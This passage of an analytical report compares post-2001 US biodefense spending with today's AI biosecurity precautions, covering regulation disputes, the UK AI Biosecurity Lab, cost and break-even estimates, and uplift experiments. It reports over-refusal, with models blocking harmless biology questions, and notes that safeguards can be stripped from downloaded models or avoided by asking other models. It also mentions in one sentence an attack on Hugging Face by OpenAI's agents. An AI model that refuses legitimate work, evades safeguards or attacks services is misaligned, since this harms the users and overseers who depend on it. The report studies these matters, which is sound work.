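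Under the suggested agenda, frightened officials impose expensive tests and approvals that a rich company can afford but smaller rivals and people who give their models away can't. Sacks argued in August 2026 that a federal regulator would become a "DMV for AI," with models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

Critics on the right and the left raise versions of this worry. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Noah (2026), in The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

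In August 2026, Amodei's main reply to critics was that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. In 2025, he had also approved of how California's law treated large and small companies differently. He said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition."

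The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, also defended him, calling the company "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025). Sacks's background is in investing too, and most people in this argument have some financial reason for their opinion.

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thinks Sacks presents a false choice, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is loose, because many people can afford to open a restaurant and very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Amodei himself says that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI. Regulation can add little to a concentration that mostly has other causes. This weakens the charge of capture, but it also means that an exemption for small companies protects firms that were never going to compete at the frontier.

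The exemptions are a weaker answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The main biological safeguards include classifiers that run on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads a model can leave them out. A rule that required such safeguards would therefore be easy for Anthropic to meet and almost impossible for a company that publishes its models. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion piece written after Anthropic's shares began trading, Wilcox (2026) accuses the company of casting suspicion on open models because they threaten its business.

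Amodei has said that he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing "the specific risks that they bring." If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would be more dangerous than selling access to it, whoever profits from the rule. A company that sells access could therefore favor the same rule for profit or for safety, so knowing its motive doesn't tell us whether the safety argument is sound, and we need evidence about the models to judge that.

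The 2026 open letter asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders is easier to judge. The burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, and no AI company would gain much over another, which counts against capture as the explanation for this particular warning. A more cynical reader could say that the AI companies were asking another industry to pay for a risk they had helped to create.

Wilcox also claims that a network of think tanks and media projects with links to Anthropic's backers amplifies the fear. The claim has some basis. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) discloses that gifts paid for part of its research, including one recommended by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funder, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early backer of Anthropic. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. There is a good reason to believe this, since RAND's report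 of early 2024 found that the models of the time did not increase the risk of an attack.

### Biological risk in laws and public institutions

Governments were involved in the choice of biology from the beginning. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test their models before release for several dangers, including biological, chemical and radiological risks. The companies had negotiated the commitments, and Amodei warned Congress about biological weapons that same month, so it's hard to say who persuaded whom. Anthropic published its first framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

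The European Union has since gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Even if one of these companies came to regard biological weapons as a distraction, it would have to keep assessing that risk to follow the code.

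California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this to include the risk that a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The casualty threshold is far below the scale of a pandemic, so the definition covers chemical attacks of the kind that Hersman and Nelson think companies neglect.

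The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the sort of exemption for smaller companies that Amodei had in mind. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, arguing that the choice was to develop AI governance thoughtfully now or "reactively tomorrow." New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, also named these weapons but set a higher threshold of harm, 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

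The European code and the California law name the category of risk, but neither sets a numerical threshold for how much uplift is too much. Each developer decides that for itself, explains its decision in a published framework, and can face penalties for failing to follow that framework. In biodefense, the government decided how serious a threat was and companies competed to supply the defense. With AI, the government increasingly names the threat, but the developer judges how serious it is.

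Public institutes can test that judgment. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Electronic Specifier's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* describes the change as a turn toward serious risks with security implications, including weapons development, and names the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory among the partners. The American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, when the Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

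Both institutes have tested models from the leading companies before release, under voluntary agreements. They are probably the best available check on exaggeration, because their staff can examine a model directly and don't sell it. But an institute with a team for biological weapons has its own reason to find the subject important, as NIAID and Homeland Security did.

The American government has also imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. The June order against Anthropic showed that officials can override a company's decision to release a model and need not publish their reasons.

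### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government brought public money and company interests together most directly when it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as the world's first organization dedicated to AI and biosecurity, with backing of up to £300 million.

That figure includes £100 million from the government. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing, credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense program. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The companies' share is therefore mostly their own services, which probably cost them less to provide than the stated value. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and "look to provide" access to its models, but no sum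 is given for its contribution. Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, is contributing its models and expertise.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organization with a scientific advisory committee, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add to its budget. It is part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative with the public health, animal health and defense science agencies. The Hindustan Times reports that the whole initiative totals £165 million. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says the other £65 million is for biological surveillance, vaccines and treatments against priority pathogens.

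The lab's mission is to help Britain understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. It will start with the narrower work of detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times describes a second aim of preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the official list of first tasks doesn't include that. The AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million in the same package, will continue to assess how dangerous the models are.

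Critics of biodefense will recognize some of this, because company leaders had warned of the threat and their companies then became partners in the response. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said of dangers including new biological threats that "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own," as quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, welcomed the lab. His move is the kind of connection that journalists looked for between agencies and defense contractors, but it is not evidence that he influenced the decision.

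The lab also differs from BioShield in that the companies are giving it services, whereas the American government was paying for products. Britain also had a reason to act that didn't depend on the companies' warnings. It had published a Biological Security Strategy in 2023, and the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* records that it was investing in vaccine manufacturing and national biosecurity centers before the lab existed. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones, so the spending could be worthwhile even if the threat from AI turned out to be small.

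The companies still gain, because credits can be spent only with the company that issued them, and scientists who build their methods around one company's models may find it hard to switch. The government can limit this by letting the lab use any model, including open ones, and by publishing what it pays for once the credits run out. If the lab then becomes a large paying customer of the two companies that helped to found it, the comparison with Emergent will be much harder to dismiss.

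## What each effort costs

AI testing costs much less than the biodefense programs did, but this comparison sets the cost of assessing a threat against the cost of defending against it. The American government paid for both after 2001, and AI companies now pay for both too. A worrying test result leads to safeguards that can cost far more than the test, so a mistaken worry about AI and biology can cost much more than the testing alone.

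### Two totals for biodefense

The standard figures for the years after 2001 come from analysts at a health security research center, then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, who reviewed the federal budget nearly every year. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefense over fiscal years 2001 to 2014. The 2014 figure was only the president's request, and without it the total was $72.1 billion. Annual funding stayed between about $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion from 2006 to 2013, except in 2009, when a large BioShield payment pushed it above $8 billion.

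Sell and Watson then classed a program as solely for biodefense if it dealt only with preventing, preparing for or limiting deliberate biological attacks on civilians. These programs, which included BioWatch and research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines, received $13.9 billion. The other $64.9 billion went to programs that had biodefense as one of several purposes, and sometimes as a secondary one. These included grants to help hospitals cope with a sudden rush of patients, NIAID's research on infectious diseases, and National Guard teams that respond to many kinds of disaster.

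Congress released BioShield's $5.6 billion in three installments, in 2004, 2005 and 2009. That is 40 percent of the biodefense money aimed only at terrorism and 7 percent of everything counted as biodefense. BioShield and BioWatch, the programs some critics concentrate on, together make up nearly half of the first total but less than a tenth of the second.

Someone who thinks the government wasted its money on an exaggerated threat will cite the $78.8 billion total, and someone who thinks the spending was a modest precaution will cite the $13.9 billion total. The cost of the exaggeration is what the government would not have spent if it had judged the threat correctly, minus the value of any other good the money did, and neither total measures that. Hospitals would have received some grants anyway. But NIAID's biodefense budget grew fiftyfold between 2000 and 2005, which is very unlikely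 to have happened without the anthrax letters, though much of the research also concerned ordinary infections.

A rough calculation shows that the amount wasted could be far from both totals. If the government would have spent half of the $64.9 billion anyway, the other half did half as much good as it cost, and the programs solely for biodefense did no good, the waste would be about $30 billion. That is more than twice the narrow total and less than 40 percent of the wide one. Other assumptions would give different amounts, and the budget figures aren't enough to determine which assumptions are right.

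Writers often quote the wide total without the breakdown. Elbe, for example, refers to about $79 billion invested in "civilian biodefense research," although much of the money paid for drugs, hospital preparation and emergency teams, and most of it had other purposes as well. The narrow total also includes some spending outside biodefense, because it counts all of BioShield, which bought treatments for radiation exposure too. The analysts used their judgment to sort the spending, and their center has long argued for more health security spending, but they published both totals and their definitions, so a skeptic can redo the sum.

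### Totals since 2014

The same center, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, later widened its subject from biodefense to health security, which also covers nuclear and chemical threats and natural epidemics. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated this spending at $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017, of which about 13 percent, or $1.6 billion, was for programs against bioterrorism. The center's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) put the total for 2018 at $14.2 billion. The administration's request for 2019 would have cut programs against biological attacks by 3 percent and raised those for influenza and emerging diseases by 8 percent.

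Watson and Watson complained that nobody in the government officially tracked total biodefense spending. Congress later ordered the White House Office of Management and Budget to do so. Its *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) counted $12.1 billion for fiscal 2022 and $11.3 billion requested for 2023, across 16 departments and agencies. These figures include work on natural outbreaks but exclude classified programs and emergency COVID-19 money. Where a program had several aims, agencies estimated what share was biodefense.

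The most recent figures cover only medical countermeasures. They come from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that now manages BioShield and the national stockpile. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) lists $6.7 billion for fiscal 2025 across four health agencies and a request for the same amount for 2026.

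| Source | Fiscal year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and Watson | 2014 (request) | $6.7 billion | Civilian biodefense, including programs with other purposes |
| Watson and Watson | 2017 | $12.9 billion | All health security, including nuclear, chemical and natural threats |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2018 | $14.2 billion | The same |
| Office of Management and Budget | 2022 | $12.1 billion | Biodefense across the government, including natural outbreaks |
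| ASPR | 2025 | $6.7 billion | Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures at four health agencies |

These figures cannot show whether biodefense spending has risen or fallen since 2014, because the definitions changed each time. The emphasis has changed, though, and is now close to what the dissenting microbiologists wanted in 2005. Pandemic influenza is the largest single item in ASPR's five-year plan, and the agencies name emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as their highest priorities.

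In the plan, ASPR estimates that the agencies need $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, about twice what they would receive if funding stayed flat. For the development agency that Congress created in 2006, the estimate rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. Officials calculated these needs "without regard to competing priorities," so the estimates reflect what planners would buy without a budget limit rather than how likely the threats are. A critic such as Leitenberg would object if anyone cited the shortfall as evidence of danger.

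### The cost of finding out

Assessment, meaning work to learn how large a threat is, received a tiny part of American biodefense spending. Sell and Watson list a Bioagent Threat Assessment Program at the Department of Homeland Security, which received $37.7 million in fiscal 2011, $19.6 million in 2012 and an estimated $27.9 million in 2013, with $35.2 million requested for 2014. The total is $120 million over four years, or $30 million a year. That was about half of one percent of civilian biodefense spending in that period, and about 5 percent of spending on programs solely for biodefense.

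The program is the closest American counterpart to testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, but its name refers to biological agents, whereas Leitenberg wanted studies of the people who might use them. The department also spent about $30 million a year running a biodefense laboratory that did some threat analysis, and counting all of that spending would double the figure. For fiscal 2023, the Office of Management and Budget reported $200 million for "threat awareness," less than 2 percent of the total. The office described its categories as dated and overlapping, so this number is only a rough guide.

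On the AI side, the best public figures are for government institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, roughly $90 million, and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, which its budget may not reflect, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The UK government has announced a separate £5 million fund, run by the institute, that pays up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security in general. The £120 million promised in October 2026 is in addition to these sums.

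The American center is much smaller. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, puts the figure at $11 million and has requested $28 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. In describing the center's urgency, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which did not involve biology. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials, a noticeable loss for an office of that size.

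Together the two institutes cost about $100 million a year before the new British money. That pays for work on every kind of AI risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. If a third of it went to biology, which is only a guess, testing AI for biological risk would cost about $33 million a year, almost the same as the Bioagent Threat Assessment Program's assessments of biological agents after 2001. AI testing looks much cheaper when compared with the billions that the United States spent on defense rather than assessment.

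The companies' own testing adds an unknown amount. The safety reports they publish with new models describe the tests but not their cost. Marshall and other researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio describe uplift studies as "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), but give no price.

As a rough guess, a study that paid 150 beginners $1,000 a week for eight weeks of laboratory work, and spent the same amount on supervisors, space and materials, would cost $2.4 million. Even five times that would be less than half of what the threat assessment program received in an average year. A large AI company could afford several such studies a year, so the weeks they take are probably a greater obstacle than the money.

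Written tests are cheaper still. For *BioTIER*, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, and experts reviewed each one three times. This probably took months of skilled work, but anyone with the questions can put them to every new model at almost no further cost. However, such tests don't measure whether a person could use the model's answers.

### What a test result sets off

A worrying test result usually commits someone to further spending, though the test itself does not. These costs are of several kinds, and public information about them is incomplete.

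Classifiers use computing power whenever someone uses the model, so their cost grows with use, whereas a stockpile costs the same however many people fall ill. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early research version of its classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In 2026 it reported that a redesigned version added about 1 percent. If a company spent $10 billion a year on running its models, the first version would add about $2.4 billion a year and the second about $100 million. Better engineering can reduce this cost quickly, so a safeguard that was too expensive last year may be worth buying now.

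Blocked requests slow scientists down. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 32 models, in which the models that blocked more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones. They argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe and that developers should target that fraction more precisely. They sort their questions into 249 that models should refuse to answer for all ordinary users, 149 that models should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that models should always answer.

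Restricting the middle set burdens legitimate biologists because it includes work they do, such as common laboratory methods in virology. Even if the filter made no mistakes, a student without a verified account would have to look elsewhere. Better classifiers can reduce wrongful refusals, but they can't help legitimate users whom the policy itself excludes.

Most blocked users lose a little time, since they can turn to a colleague, a textbook or another company's model. If 100,000 biologists each lost an hour worth $60 every month, the loss would be $72 million a year. An 85 percent fall in false blocks, like the one Anthropic reported for Fable 5, would reduce it to about $11 million. Both sums are illustrative, and they leave out research people abandon or never attempt, which could matter more and is much harder to count.

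Vetted access avoids part of this loss but requires scientists to prove who they are and what they are working on. University researchers can do this fairly easily, but independent scientists, people at small firms and researchers in countries where the company has few contacts may find it harder. Marshall and colleagues would require even closer vetting for the most dangerous set and open it only to biosecurity specialists who test whether safeguards work.

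Delaying a model's release costs its developer sales. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asked American agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The delay would be limited, because a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

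Anthropic's reported revenue is $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month. The company would keep selling its existing models while a new one was under review, so it would lose only the extra revenue from the new model. If that model raised revenue by 5 percent, a month's delay would cost about $270 million and two months about $540 million. That is a few times the combined yearly budget of the British and American institutes. Only part of this cost would be attributable to biological risk, because the review would cover other dangers too. A company could also shorten the delay by running its own final tests during the review.

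Public defense programs are the cost most like the biodefense spending of the 2000s. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes the new AI Biosecurity Lab. That is two and a half times the AI Security Institute's previous yearly budget, and more than the £130 million that Eastern Eye reports for new cyber-defense projects in the same package. Britain now spends heavily on defending against biological threats as well as on measuring them. It is hard to say how much of the £165 million to attribute to fears about AI, just as it is hard to say how much of the $64.9 billion to attribute to fears of terrorism, because surveillance and vaccines are also useful in natural epidemics.

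### Who pays

Taxpayers bore nearly all the cost of biodefense, while the burden of AI precautions is spread more widely. Companies pay for their own tests and classifiers and pass some of the expense on to customers, biologists lose time, and taxpayers fund the institutes and the new programs. Private spending also has a cost to society, because the staff and computing could have been used for something else, including work on other dangers.

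Critics of biodefense could look up the budget and argue about it, as the 758 scientists did in 2005. Critics of AI precautions have no such total, because no one adds up the computing used to run classifiers, the questions people abandon and the sales companies postpone. A company knows its own expenses and delayed sales but has much less reason to notice the hours a biologist loses after a model refuses a question.

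When a company pays to prevent an epidemic, everyone benefits, including people who have never used its products and customers of rivals that spent nothing. Companies acting alone would therefore tend to spend too little on such protection, even if they estimated the threat correctly. This counts against the idea that AI companies must be overspending on biology. It is also an argument for common rules, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported.

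Uneven safeguards can also waste money. Marshall and colleagues point out that someone refused by one model can ask another, or piece together an answer from several. The careful company and its customers then bear the full cost, while the public gets only part of the protection.

### The break-even probability

Costs are hard to judge without some idea of the benefits. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, spent years arguing that American counterterrorism spending after 2001 was excessive. They calculated how likely an attack would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself, and left readers to judge whether that likelihood was believable. This method doesn't require knowing how likely an attack actually is.

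The reasoning is short. A precaution's expected benefit each year is the yearly chance of an attack, times the loss an attack would cause, times the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution is worth buying if this exceeds its yearly cost. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss from an attack × share of risk removed)

An attack that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million per death, which is about the value American regulators use. If biodefense costs $5.6 billion a year, the average of Sell and Watson's wide total, and removes 20 percent of the risk, it would save an expected $200 billion if an attack were otherwise certain. (BioShield's appropriation was also $5.6 billion, but for ten years.) Since $5.6 billion is 2.8 percent of $200 billion, the spending pays for itself only if the chance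 of an attack is at least 2.8 percent a year, or about one in 36.

The same formula gives very different answers for other inputs. All of them are illustrative, and every row assumes a loss of $1 trillion:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian biodefense | $5.6 billion | 20% | 2.8% |
| All civilian biodefense, if it works badly | $5.6 billion | 1% | 56% |
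| Programs solely for biodefense | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% |
| AI testing | $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| AI testing, if it changes little | $100 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| AI testing and safeguards together | $1 billion | 5% | 2% |

In this example, testing costs one fifty-sixth as much as biodefense, but the probability of attack at which it breaks even may be lower than biodefense's or several times higher. This depends on how much risk each removes, since a cheap measure that removes almost none can be a worse purchase than an expensive one that removes a lot.

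The difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent is easier to judge when the estimate is broken into separate guesses. If AI accounts for a fifth of the risk of a biological attack, half of that comes through models whose developers test them, safeguards stop half of those attempts, and one time in five the safeguards exist only because of the tests, then multiplying these gives 1 percent. If capable models without safeguards are so easy to download that only 5 percent of the AI risk comes through the tested ones, the result falls to 0.1 percent for the same spending on testing. The value of one company's precautions therefore depends heavily on what its competitors release.

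In the survey of 46 experts, the median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. By these rough figures, none of the measures in the table pays for itself at 0.3 percent, but programs solely for biodefense and the more effective version of AI testing do at 1.5 percent. However, the experts also counted accidents, and many of the deaths would occur outside the country that paid for the precaution.

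Defenders of biodefense would object that the assumed loss is too small. If the typical epidemic killed seven million people, the confirmed death toll of COVID-19, the loss would be $70 trillion at the same valuation, and the break-even probability for all civilian biodefense would fall from 2.8 percent to 0.04 percent. The break-even probability for AI testing would fall by the same proportion. An exaggerated estimate of the consequences can therefore justify a program as easily as an exaggerated probability can. Assuming that AI-enabled weapons might threaten humanity's existence, as Kamala Harris suggested in 2023, can justify almost any precaution, so the method no longer distinguishes good precautions from bad ones.

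They could also object that the formula ignores other benefits. If the hospital grants and disease research in the wide total were worth half their cost in ordinary years, the net cost of biodefense would be $2.8 billion a year and the break-even probability would be 1.4 percent. For AI safeguards, a similar correction would mostly raise the cost, because it would have to include the research they block. It would lower the cost if testing also found flaws whose repair made the model better at ordinary biology.

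The critics' best reply is that the 20 percent reduction in risk is a guess, and GAO's doubts about BioWatch suggest that some programs removed very little risk. The method makes explicit a guess about probability that officials had been avoiding, but it also requires an equally uncertain guess about effectiveness. For AI, part of the guess about effectiveness can be tested by trying to get past a safeguard and recording how often the attempts succeed, although this doesn't show how many real attackers would try.

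Assessment can also pay for itself without preventing any attack. If $30 million a year spent on studying biological agents had moved 1 percent of the $5.6 billion biodefense budget from a useless program to a useful one, it would have redirected $56 million, nearly twice its cost. An AI company gains in the same way if a reassuring test leads it to remove a filter that annoys its customers. A company that keeps every safeguard whatever its tests show does not get this benefit.

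## What evidence supports each threat assessment

A break-even calculation shows how likely an attack must be to justify a precaution, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. After 2001, officials tried to estimate that probability with staged exercises and expert judgment. Since 2023, researchers studying AI have also used experiments.

### Dark Winter

In June 2001, a research center then at Johns Hopkins ran a two-day exercise called Dark Winter with several partner organizations. The same center later produced the yearly biodefense budget analyses. Former officials played the National Security Council, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. In the script, terrorists had infected about 3,000 people with smallpox at shopping centers in three states. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few for the whole country. By the end, the simulated epidemic had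 caused 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the organizers projected that it could reach three million cases.

That projection assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, 3,000 cases become 30,000, then 300,000, then three million. Modelers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who studied a smallpox release the same year assumed that each patient would infect three others, which turns 3,000 cases into 81,000 after three rounds of infection. The organizers took their higher rate from outbreaks that began when travelers carried smallpox into Europe. Many Americans also had no immunity because routine vaccination had stopped in 1972, which supported a high rate. But transmission falls once health workers start isolating patients, so a rate from the start of an outbreak is a poor guide to its later course.

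Dark Winter also skipped the hardest part of the attack, which was obtaining the virus. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. The script assumed the terrorists had it. That was reasonable for an exercise about how a government would cope, but it means that Dark Winter provided no information about how likely such an attack was. Lentzos and colleagues note that exercises often use worst cases, and cite one from 2021 about a genetically engineered mpox virus. Rocco Casagrande's 2023 demonstration with test tubes had the same limitation, because it made a scenario vivid without measuring its probability.

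### The 2006 risk assessment

In its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, the Department of Homeland Security tried to quantify and compare the threats from 28 biological agents. Its analysts used an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps such as choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing it and releasing it without getting caught. Specialists judged the probability of each branch. A computer then multiplied the probabilities along every path and combined the results with models of how many people would fall ill.

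Multiplying specialists' probability estimates for each step of an attack also multiplies the errors in those estimates. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the specialists put the probability of each one 20 percent too high. The estimated chance of completing all ten would then be about six times too high, although no single estimate looks unreasonable.

The National Academies committee that found mathematical mistakes in the assessment in 2008 also had deeper objections. It thought the model was needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the available data could support. It also criticized the analysts for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. A terrorist who learns that the government has stockpiled anthrax vaccine may choose a different kind of attack, so a model that keeps the probability of an anthrax attack fixed will exaggerate the benefit of buying the vaccine.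 The committee wanted models in which the attacker responds to the defender.

The 2006 assessment was more systematic than the earlier slogans, but it still based its estimates of terrorists' behavior on specialists' opinions rather than on the studies of particular groups that Leitenberg wanted.

### Expert surveys

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) cites a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. That is about 13 percent a year, the same rate as in the commission's failed forecast for 2013. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, so whether Lugar's experts were wrong depends on what counts as an attack. No attack took place on the scale most people would have imagined.

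Experts also disagree widely with one another. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, points out that two analysts of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions, and that the same thing happened in a dispute over laboratory accidents. Terrorist attacks are so rare that expert judgment is often the main evidence available, and a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten may not find out for decades.

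### The first experiments with chatbots

An uplift study can produce results within weeks. In the earliest well-known exercise, in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked three small groups of students without scientific training to question chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. According to Lentzos and colleagues, the reports that followed helped bring the subject to senior policymakers' attention. But the exercise had no group that used only the internet, so it could not measure uplift.

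RAND and OpenAI added that comparison in studies published in early 2024. RAND assigned 45 people, in 15 teams, to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with and without GPT-4, and the small gains with GPT-4 were not significant either. Both studies are now out of date, because RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and developers have released several generations since.

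Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed this early work and concluded that the popular concern about AI and biology had no adequate scientific support. They found that the studies were small and that companies did not always publish their methods. Anthropic, for example, had reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people took part. Three of the four studies they compared involved the same contractor, Casagrande's company Gryphon Scientific.

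Like Lentzos and colleagues, they mainly objected that finding information is only an early stage of an attack. They knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at the later stages. They recommended studying every stage of an attack, focusing more on specialized biological software than on general chatbots, and defining exactly how a model was supposed to cause harm. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and could gain from lighter rules, though others worked at universities and a research institute.

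The critique overstates what the negative results mean. An experiment with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant leaves a moderate one possible. Peppin and colleagues were right that the studies had not shown a meaningful increase in risk, but the studies were too small to show that there was none. Their other complaints were about missing research, and the best replies have been new studies that put novices in a laboratory, compared them with experts on difficult problems and tried to model an attack from beginning to end. The results support parts of the critique and weaken others.

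### The laboratory trial

The largest test of practical skill comes from Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

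The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid. The trial's main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

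Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). One more success with models and one fewer without would have reversed the order. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

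Despite the small counts, the trial rules out a large absolute gain from models of that generation on these tasks, but it gives little evidence about a relative gain. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. A 40 percent success rate would have meant about 31 people instead of four, so the models plainly did not have the expected effect. A standard calculation from the two counts puts the model group's success rate between ten percentage points lower and seven points higher than the internet group's. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

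The individual tasks gave more information because more people completed them. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. Those with models also finished that task about six days earlier.

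Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86 percent. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished the core tasks. The interval also includes no effect and a modest reduction in success.

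They also found that the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. But it suggests that models helped people get started and go further, even though the two groups ended up almost level. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio read the trial similarly, as evidence of a gap between the knowledge models contain and what people can do with them, along with some uplift on parts of the work.

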